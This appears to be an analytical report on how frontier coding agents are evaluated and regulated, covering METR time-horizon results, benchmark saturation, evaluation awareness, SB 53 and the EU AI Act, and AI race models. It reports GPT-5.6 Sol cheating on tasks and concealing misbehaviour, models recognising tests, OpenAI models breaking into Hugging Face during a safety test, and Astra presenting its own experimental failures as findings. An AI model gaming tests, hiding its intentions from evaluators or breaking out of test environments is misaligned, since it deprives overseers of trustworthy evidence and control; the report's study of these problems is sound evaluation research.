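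A step can also be small on one measure and large on another. The UK institute tested how well Astra solves competition mathematics without writing out any reasoning. This matters for safety because developers look for bad intentions in a model's written reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% chance of solving problems that take a person 3.6 minutes. Astra had the same chance on problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, though the institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would not have covered this kind of change. It covered automated AI research and models that escape human control, but not misuse, weapons or alignment. METR also assumed that OpenAI's answers were true without verifying them.

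Evaluators could solve part of the problem by comparing each model with the last one that had a full test, rather than with the last release. They could spend four weeks on a model if the time horizon has at least doubled since that test, and one week otherwise. At the pace in the table, every third release would get four weeks. The average would be two weeks per release, and five labs would need 1.7 teams instead of 3.3. Evaluators would need similar triggers for other abilities, such as hacking or hidden reasoning.

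Such a rule depends on quick tests that can tell a small capability gain from a large one. METR's 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, a nearly fivefold range. Comparisons between two models are more precise because METR gives both largely the same tasks, but a 1.3-fold change is still hard to detect. METR (2026) could not get a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, largely because the model cheated often. METR instead relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other models. The past trend can't show whether a new model still follows it, so that conclusion depended heavily on OpenAI's own scores.

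## Can the tests still measure the newest coding agents?

METR could not get a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, and a longer access window would not have fixed this. METR had too few tasks that were hard enough for the model, and the model cheated so often that the result depended mainly on how METR scored the cheating. Other recent models raise the same problems. Some also notice when they are being tested, which makes their good behaviour hard to interpret.

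### Three time horizons for one model

METR counts a run as cheating when the model improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In its June 2026 evaluation, METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same harness. It calculated Sol's time horizon under three scoring rules.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
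|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. METR recently estimated that horizons double in a little over four months. At that rate, the best models would need more than a year and a half to improve that much.

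Each rule has a flaw that more testing time would not remove. Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol could not have solved those tasks honestly, when it may have taken a shorter route. Counting it as success assumes the opposite. Leaving the attempts out avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

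METR relied instead on OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend. Extending the trend from Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 14 hours in February, gives roughly 30 hours for a leading model in late June. Both intervals in the table include 30 hours, so Sol's results are compatible with the trend but do little to confirm it. After placing Sol close to other leading models, METR judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

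That conclusion is reasonable because full automation is a very high threshold. The time-horizon data would be little help in judging whether a model had passed a lower one. For example, if a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 50 hours, Sol would have needed them under two of the scoring rules but not the third.

### Too few long tasks

METR had reached the limit of what its tasks could measure before it tested Sol. In March 2026, it tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours (95% confidence interval: 8.5 to 55 hours), according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. When METR published the result in May, it warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

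To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails. METR (2026) had expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more. That is too few, as METR's fitted success curve shows. Suppose all 31 take exactly eight hours, and success falls with task length as gradually as it did for Opus 4.6.

| True time horizon | Chance of passing an 8-hour task | Expected passes out of 31 |
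|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 59% | 18 |
| 32 hours | 68% | 21 |
| 64 hours | 75% | 23 |

A model with twice the horizon would pass only about three more tasks. METR found seven faulty tasks when it checked GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's failures, so a few undetected faults could hide a doubling. Repeating the same tasks would not help much, because an agent tends to pass a given task every time or fail it every time, so METR needs new, longer tasks.

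"At least 16 hours" is therefore a minimum, which is useful for showing that a model has become capable enough to need stronger safeguards. Arguing that a model is safe because it can't do something requires an upper limit on its abilities, and METR's tasks could no longer provide a reliable one.

### What developers use when a test is saturated

A test is saturated when the best models pass nearly all of it. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests hacking. OpenAI describes these scores as the most that the tests can measure. If Astra's successor also scores 100% on ExploitBench, the test won't show whether it is slightly or vastly better at hacking.

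A saturated test is a bigger problem for a developer that argues its model is too weak to cause serious harm than for one that accepts its model is dangerous and relies on filters and restricted access. The second developer mainly needs to show that those safeguards work. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, complains that Anthropic's tests of autonomy are "fully saturated" and that the company now decides based on impressions.

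Outsiders find such judgments hard to check. In February 2026, Anthropic published a report arguing that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report with access to some non-public material and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, though the risk may still have been very low.

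METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, on five long or open-ended tasks and had access to the model for 10 business days. One task was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. A task like this is harder to saturate because a faster run always scores better. But five tasks are too few for a success curve, so the evaluators have to rely more on their own judgment.

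METR looked at whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR did not check the model against any threshold in Anthropic's policies or assess its alignment. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 "remains far from substituting" for its researchers and that its own measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. It said external test findings were consistent with this.

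Anthropic's announcement seven weeks later that it had met its threshold for AI research does not contradict this. The company based that announcement partly on models it expected to build, which a test of Opus 5.5 can't measure. METR (2026) makes a similar point about capability trends, which show an acceleration only after some model has the new abilities.

A test can still be useful while models fail parts of it, as Anthropic's case on biological weapons shows. The company judged that Opus 5.5 could not help produce novel weapons to the degree covered by its policy, partly because the model had not improved on several specific weaknesses that had ruled out the same ability in Mythos 5.1. Outsiders can question whether those weaknesses matter, but they know which failures the claim depends on.

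METR has moved away from testing individual models. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine model evaluation reports from 2025 and only two from 2026, on Sol and Opus 5.5. METR now also studies developers' internal evidence, as it did at Anthropic in the autumn. It can learn far more from that evidence than from a test score, but it could not publish most of what it found most informative.

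### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It mainly affects behavioural tests, because a model that behaves well during a test may behave differently with a customer. METR noticed Sol reasoning about the test environment, and in roughly half of Apollo's samples, GPT-6 Astra suspected it was being tested.

If suspicion were random, evaluators could correct for it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of sessions when it doesn't suspect a test, never misbehaves when it does, and suspects a test in 45% of test runs. Evaluators would see misbehaviour in 0.55% of runs, a little over half the true rate.

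But suspicion probably depends on the scenario. To find out whether a model would steal a password, evaluators have to leave one within its reach, which can look staged. The model may then be most suspicious in the runs that would otherwise have revealed a problem. If it suspects a test in 95% of those runs, the observed rate falls to 0.05%, compared with a true rate of 1%. Evaluators who read the model's reasoning can count only the suspicions it writes down.

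METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. According to an automated summary by PulseAugur, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but was concerned that evaluation awareness might weaken the assessment of the model's alignment.

Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, both in METR's tests and in incidents that OpenAI disclosed. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR might become more worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

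The first half of the argument works for tendencies that show as openly as Sol's cheating did. It is weaker for a model that hides its intentions well, because that model would leave the same record as one with nothing to hide. METR says an ordinary test before release can't determine whether a model is hiding its intentions, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. A clean behavioural test shows that the model behaved well under test conditions, so a developer claiming the model is safe needs other evidence that it will behave well elsewhere.

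One response is to make the tests more realistic. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the company added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, but that its testing still has limits. Testing powerful agents can be dangerous. In July, Axios reported that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. OpenAI later modelled a new evaluation on the incident.

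### How long a hard test stays useful

METR published its enlarged set of tasks at the end of January 2026. The set could measure the most capable models for only about two months, because by March Mythos Preview was too capable for it. Kinniment and colleagues published the update on 20 November, about eight months later. It added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

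Other tests have lasted longer, but some have become outdated just as fast:

- OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and said in February 2026 that it had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.
- On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%. Its successor, Opus 5, took the lead in July 2026 with 30.2%, as The Decoder reports. In September, OpenAI reported 99.9% for Astra, though its set-up may have differed.
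- The best models went from struggling to win the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of games at its basic difficulty in six months, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*.

In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how often eight developers beat their own previous best scores on 20 benchmarks. The typical developer did so every 3.1 months in coding and every 2.5 months on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, although only three developers had enough Cybench results to include. These figures don't measure how much scores rose, and a benchmark can remain useful after many small gains. Still, if a coding test takes ten months to build, the typical developer will have beaten its previous best about three times before the test appears.

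Longer tasks are also more expensive to build. METR usually has skilled people do each task so that it knows how long the task takes. Suppose it wanted 30 tasks of 64 hours each, with three people attempting every one:

30 × 3 × 64 = 5,760 hours

That is nearly three years of full-time work. Many people could work at once, so the main obstacle is money, and the cost doubles each time the tasks need to be twice as long. METR can estimate the times instead, as it did for the new tasks in November, but then any error in the estimates causes an error in the time horizon.

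EquiStamp's planned harder hacking benchmark depends on unpublished software flaws, and 40 of them at $50,000 to $100,000 each would cost $2 million to $4 million. A frontier lab could easily afford this, but a small evaluator might not be able to, and EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A flaw also loses much of its value as a test item once the software's maker repairs it, but an evaluator that keeps the flaw secret leaves the software's users exposed.

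One frontier lab suggested to Canal that its model could find new flaws by itself. This would be cheaper, but a test built only from flaws the model had already found would reveal little about what the model can't do. More generally, models are not yet good at designing tests. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and judged none of the evaluations useful.

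Evaluators can keep a test useful for longer by keeping its questions secret, so that developers can't train on them. Dave and colleagues tried this in a simulated market with six developers and 13 benchmarks. On ten of the benchmarks, secrecy brought scores closer to how well the models served their users, but it widened the gap on the other three. Those three got worse because their secret versions gave more credit for skills developers had already focused on. The result depends on many assumptions in the simulation, but it gives evaluators a reason to check that the secret questions test the same skills as the public ones.

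A reply in the online discussion *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* suggests cheaper measurements, such as having AI models judge how hard a task is or collecting data from ordinary use. According to the reply, METR might be able to tell whether agents make people ten times as productive, but not whether a time horizon exceeds 200 hours. The productivity question matters more for a claim about automated AI research.

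### Equal scores and unequal work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that people grade the results by the standards they apply to employees. A score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. An employee would have had to revise work of that quality.

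One of Astra's mistakes is especially relevant to evaluators. In a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so evaluators can't safely leave the grading to them.

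With only 11 tasks in the October round, large differences on two or three could produce a gap of that size. But there are good reasons to expect models with the same index score to differ. The index combines many subjects, so it can hide differences in individual subjects. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Most benchmarks also consist of work that is easy to grade, and developers sometimes train for them.

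The gap also doesn't show how much better Fable is. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that a small increase in a benchmark score can reflect a large increase in ability, or the reverse. This is also true of Epoch's grades, since a model may earn the easy points first and the last few may be much harder to earn.

The shortfall on real work supports some safety claims. Agents that still need people to correct their research are less likely to be able to run a whole research programme alone, whatever their benchmark scores. The shortfall is much less reassuring about hacking, where one success is enough. The 17-point gap also weakens the argument that a new model is safe to release because it scores no higher than one already on sale. Two models with the same index score can still differ in the ability that matters for a particular danger,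 so evaluators have to test for that danger directly.

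## Which coding products must be tested, and by whom?

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, requires the developers of the largest models to publish their testing policies and results. No California law sets a safety test that a coding agent must pass before it goes on sale. The EU requires the company that provides a model to test it. Responsibility is therefore hard to assign for coding tools, where one company may train a model, another may retrain it, and a third may sell it inside an editor.

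### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Computing power and revenue determine who has to comply. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations. A company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

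A large frontier developer has to publish a safety framework and comply with it. When it deploys a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much third-party evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can report that. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses.

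Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable chance that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evading control. According to an official analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill prescribes no particular standards and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how they assess" such risks.

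AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach by arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed rules. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) adds that companies have much of the relevant expertise and that their disclosures give lawmakers evidence for later rules. These points are reasonable, but the quality of that evidence is limited by the tests each company chooses to run.

Two newer California laws deal with auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). SB 813 creates a voluntary system of approved verification organisations, and the state has until May 2027 to set the criteria for them. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029. In November 2026 the governor's office recommended mandatory standards and independent testing (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*,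 2026), but these are not yet law.

### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York and Illinois have also built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and will require them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million.

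Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. A developer that releases a new model every ten weeks would release about five between audits.

The EU's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, in which people try to make the model misbehave. Under the Code of Practice, signatories normally bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar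 to one already shown to be safe.

### Three cases

Responsibility is clearest when a lab sells its own agent, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, because one company trains the model, builds the harness and deals with the customer. Anthropic must evaluate the model under EU law if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, and must also publish a report under California law if training took more than 10²⁶.

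Some code editors resell a model that another company trained, as Cursor does with Claude. SB 53 counts a model as deployed once its developer lets a third party use it or combine it with other software, so the lab must publish its report by the time the editor's maker receives the model for its customers. Reselling the model does not make the editor's maker a frontier developer, because it did not train the model. In the EU, too, the lab remains responsible for evaluating the model.

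Neither rule requires anyone to test the combination of model, tools and permissions that the customer uses. SB 53 also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. Suppose an editor stops asking for approval before an agent deletes files, and the agent then wipes a company's database. The lab could blame the missing approval step, and the editor's maker could blame the model's decision. A court might well find that the model contributed, but neither rule would have required either company to look for the problem beforehand.

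The third case is a coding company that retrains an open-weight model, as Cursor did when it built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. By Cursor's account, 85% of the computing power went into its own training, so an estimate for Kimi gives one for Composer as well. Kimi K2.5 uses about 32 billion parameters for each token and learned from roughly 30 trillion tokens. A standard rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token:

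6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) = 5.8 × 10²⁴

If that is the other 15%, the rest follows.

| | Estimated operations |
|---|---|
| Moonshot's training of Kimi K2.5 | 0.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Cursor's further training | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Composer 2.5 in total | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| EU threshold | 1 × 10²⁵ |
| California threshold | 10 × 10²⁵ |

SB 53 counts the computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. It is less clear whether Cursor has to add Moonshot's operations to its own, because the law defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used" enough computing power. Even the combined total for Composer 2.5 is well below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and Kimi is below it too, so on these estimates neither company has to report either model to California.

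In the EU, by contrast, Cursor would probably have to evaluate Composer 2.5. Guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 suggest treating a company that modifies a model as its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Cursor's further training took more than five times as much as the original training, so Cursor would count as the provider. The evaluation requirement would probably apply because the total exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and the estimate of that total would have to be almost four times too high to change this.

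SpaceX's new ownership of Cursor does not by itself make Cursor a frontier developer under SB 53, because the law combines affiliated companies' revenue but not their computing power. The law's definitions also do not mention joint training, so if one of the companies' joint Grok models takes more than 10²⁶ operations to train, it is unclear whether one or both companies must report on it.

### What happens when the model changes

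In California, a developer must publish a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. The law doesn't define that term, so each large developer decides for itself when a change is substantial enough, and must describe in its framework how it decides.

This works well enough for a numbered release such as Fable 5.2, but badly for live training like Cursor's, which can produce a checkpoint every five hours, or up to 144 in a month. A developer could reasonably treat each checkpoint as minor, even if the last differed greatly from the first. Later training also counts towards the 10²⁶ threshold, so a model could cross it between two updates and become a frontier model without a launch to draw attention to the change.

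A new harness is even less likely to require a report, since it leaves the model unchanged. The EU's Code handles this better, because signatories have to update their report to the EU's AI Office if further training, new tools or more computing power per answer materially changes what the model can do. They generally update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, even without such a change. But the Code covers only models with systemic risk, so an agent built on a smaller model isn't covered, however much its harness improves.

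### Frontier models below the threshold

A compute threshold can miss powerful models. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

The figure shows that these models fall outside SB 53 only if it includes later stages of training, which the law also counts. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic clarified that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. On that basis, most of the year's Claude models are not frontier models under California law, and Anthropic did not have to publish reports on them. It has nonetheless published system cards for models it may not have had to report on.

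Some models may still be exempt. Vladimir_Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Mythos and Fable probably exceeded 10²⁶ operations and that several Opus models did not. If so, Anthropic's strongest models would be covered, but the ones just behind them would not.

Training methods keep improving, so a model can be capable without a huge training run. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a level of ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can reduce the compute needed further. The AI Act's count of training compute includes what is used to generate training data, but SB 53 doesn't mention it.

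Anthropic has recommended since June that California lower its threshold to 10²⁵, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. It expects to be affected more than most of its rivals, because it believes it trains more efficiently. The change would probably cover Composer 2.5 as well, and SpaceX's revenue would help to make Cursor a large frontier developer. But with sixfold yearly gains, a tenfold cut lasts only about 15 months before the same abilities slip under the new threshold:

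log 10 ÷ log 6 = 1.29 years

A fixed threshold also captures more and more models that are no longer at the frontier. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Regulators could read hundreds of reports on ordinary models and still miss an efficient new one that falls below the threshold.

The main advantage of compute as a criterion for testing is that a developer can estimate it before training begins. Finding out whether a model has dangerous abilities requires testing it, so a law that required tests only for dangerous models could not identify those models without testing them first. SB 53 reflects this advantage. Every year, starting by 1 January 2027, the California Department of Technology must review the definitions set out on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page and consider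 whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can check.

At present outsiders mostly can't check, because labs keep their training figures secret for competitive reasons. Before Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Nesov now thinks some of them took fewer than 10²⁶, which would make the guess at least three times too high, enough to put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

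A lower compute threshold wouldn't fix every gap either. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish blamed the threshold for leaving the Hugging Face break-in outside SB 53, IT之家 reports. California said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). All but one of the law's categories of reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that increases catastrophic risk. A break-in that hurt nobody could therefore go unreported even if the model were far above the 10²⁶ compute threshold. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the incident (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

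### What makes a company test again

SB 53 lets developers define what counts as a substantial change, so their own frameworks matter a good deal. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, the three from Cohere, NVIDIA and xAI (now part of SpaceX) don't specify when or how often to test.

The frameworks use different triggers for testing. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the one in METR's comparison, called for a full assessment after either a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better training methods) or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, aimed for a test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework relied more on events. It applied to new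 frontier models, major changes in how people could use an existing model, and small updates that brought unexpectedly large gains.

Each kind of trigger catches some of the changes that coding tools go through and misses others.

| Change | Added compute | Elapsed time | New release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A numbered update, such as Composer 2.5 | If the extra training is large enough | At the next deadline | Yes |
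| A checkpoint every five hours | Once enough training has accumulated | At the next deadline | Only if the developer counts it as a release |
| A new harness for the same model | No | At the next deadline, if testers use the new harness | Only if the policy covers agents as well as models |
| A lab's model in another company's editor | No | At the lab's next deadline, if it tests in that editor | Usually not |

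A deadline is the only trigger that can catch all four, but it may come late. A company that shipped a checkpoint every five hours would release 876 of them before a six-month deadline. OpenAI's rule about unexpected gains could catch a sudden jump sooner, but only if somebody runs at least a quick test.

Many of the promises are also vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so the low scores do not simply mean that the criteria were impossible to meet.

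These scores measure written commitments, and a company may test more than it promises. The wording still matters under SB 53, because a developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. Stelling and colleagues say it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. They also found that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" make it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word. The law thus gives developers a reason to avoid specific promises, since a promise to retest every three months is much easier to break than one to retest "as appropriate".

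### What coding-tool companies publish

Magic is the only coding specialist on METR's list, which includes neither Anysphere nor Cognition. xAI is also on the list and signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code in 2025, so SpaceX inherited some commitments that could apply to the joint Grok models. However, xAI's framework had no schedule for evaluations.

Cursor's report on Composer 2 gives only coding scores. In August 2026, Cursor announced that it had earned AIUC-1, a certificate for agent security and reliability. This is useful to a business that worries about leaked data or a malfunctioning agent. But outsiders can't learn from the certificate alone how often Composer can write a working exploit, or whether that changed after the last round of training.

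*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that the developers of 25 out of 30 prominent agents disclosed no internal safety results. Codex and Claude Code were among the few with published safety evaluations of the agent itself. Both come from frontier labs, which already test the underlying models and can report tests of the harness in the same system card. A toolmaker that starts with someone else's model has to build a testing team from scratch, and in California it can retrain that model extensively before the law requires it to publish anything.

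## Does competition make developers do less safety work?

Most coding-tool companies can sell an agent without publishing any safety results, so how much they test depends largely on how testing affects their business. A developer that tests longer may lose customers to a faster rival, but an agent that wrecks a customer's files also drives customers away. Theorists have mostly studied the disadvantage of being slow.

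### More teams, less caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

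A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between teams. Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If it gives up a little safety, its chance of winning rises by the same amount however many rivals it has. The cost is a higher chance of disaster in races it would have won anyway, and with n equal teams it wins only one race in n. More rivals therefore make it cheaper to be reckless. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its own choice, each team picks:

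s = µ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose full safety. With µ = 1 and e = 0.5, teams choose full safety when there are two of them. With three teams, safety falls to 0.67, which means a 33% chance of disaster. With five, it falls to 0.4, which means a 60% chance.

The danger also depends on what the teams know about each other and on how much their capabilities vary. With e = 0.5, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

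| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Every team's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

When capabilities vary widely (µ = 5), skimping on safety rarely changes who wins, so teams take fewer risks. Adding teams can also make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

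AI developers publish benchmark scores, so their situation is closest to the bottom row, where adding teams always increases the danger. A four-week test would use up more than half of a typical lead, so testing can also determine who leads, and the columns for µ = 1 are probably the better guide.

But the model by Armstrong and colleagues assumes that the first team to finish wins everything, that only the winner's AI can cause harm, and that safety work does nothing except slow a team down. None of these assumptions fits coding agents well. The lead changes often, labs that fall behind keep selling, and some safety work improves the product. The model shows how a race can erode safety, but it doesn't measure how much the current race has done so.

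### Why unsafe play is tempting

Two experiments reported in 2026 used a simpler race. Two players each run a company and choose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. A Safe move takes the company forward one step and an Unsafe move one and a half. Each move also earns points:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

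Unsafe earns more in every round, whatever the rival does. Two unsafe players even earn more per round than two safe ones.

The risk from choosing Unsafe comes at the end of the game, which lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. The company that is ahead at the end wins 100 points, or each gets 50 if they tie. But a winner may then suffer a setback and lose all its points, including those from earlier rounds. The chance of a setback is a fixed maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which that company chose Unsafe. The loser keeps its points and faces no risk of a setback.

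Over nine rounds, two players who are always safe expect 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 points each. If p is the maximum risk, two players who are always unsafe expect:

(1 − p) × (50 + 9 × 2) = (1 − p) × 68

Mutual safety is therefore better whenever the maximum risk is above about 13%. The next table gives one player's expected points for each combination.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
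|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At a maximum risk of 60%, a player does better by staying safe only if the rival does too. Staying safe against a safe rival earns 59 points, compared with 49 for always playing Unsafe. Against an unsafe rival, staying safe earns 5 points, compared with 27 for playing Unsafe too.

Even two careful players have a reason to cheat a little. In a nine-round game, a single Unsafe move against a rival who is always safe wins the race by half a step. It carries a setback risk of only 60% ÷ 9, or 6.7%, and the expected result is:

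(1 − 0.067) × (100 + 2.4 + 8 × 1) = 103 points

A developer deciding whether to skip one test before one release faces a similar choice, because the time saved is certain and the added risk looks small.

### What people and language models did

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play this game online for money, with the 100-point prize worth £2. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Each pair played with a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. After the first round, players chose Unsafe 64%, 56% and 56% of the time at these risk levels, and 58% overall.

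The results supported neither hypothesis that the researchers had registered in advance. Players took no fewer risks at the 90% risk level than at the 60% level, and a separate test of how much risk people like to take did not predict their choices. The researchers later added a 10% group, whose players were more often unsafe. However, 69% of that group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so the groups differed in nationality as well as risk level.

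The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis and is weaker than the title suggests. The clearest pattern was imitation. A player's odds of playing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also played Unsafe more often after rounds in which both players had been safe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113).

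The experiment also can't show that competition makes people less careful, because every participant had a rival. It would have needed a comparison group that developed the same technology alone. In the game, a setback hurts only the player who took the risk, whereas a dangerous AI model can hurt people who had no part in the decision. A real developer could therefore have less reason to be careful than these players did.

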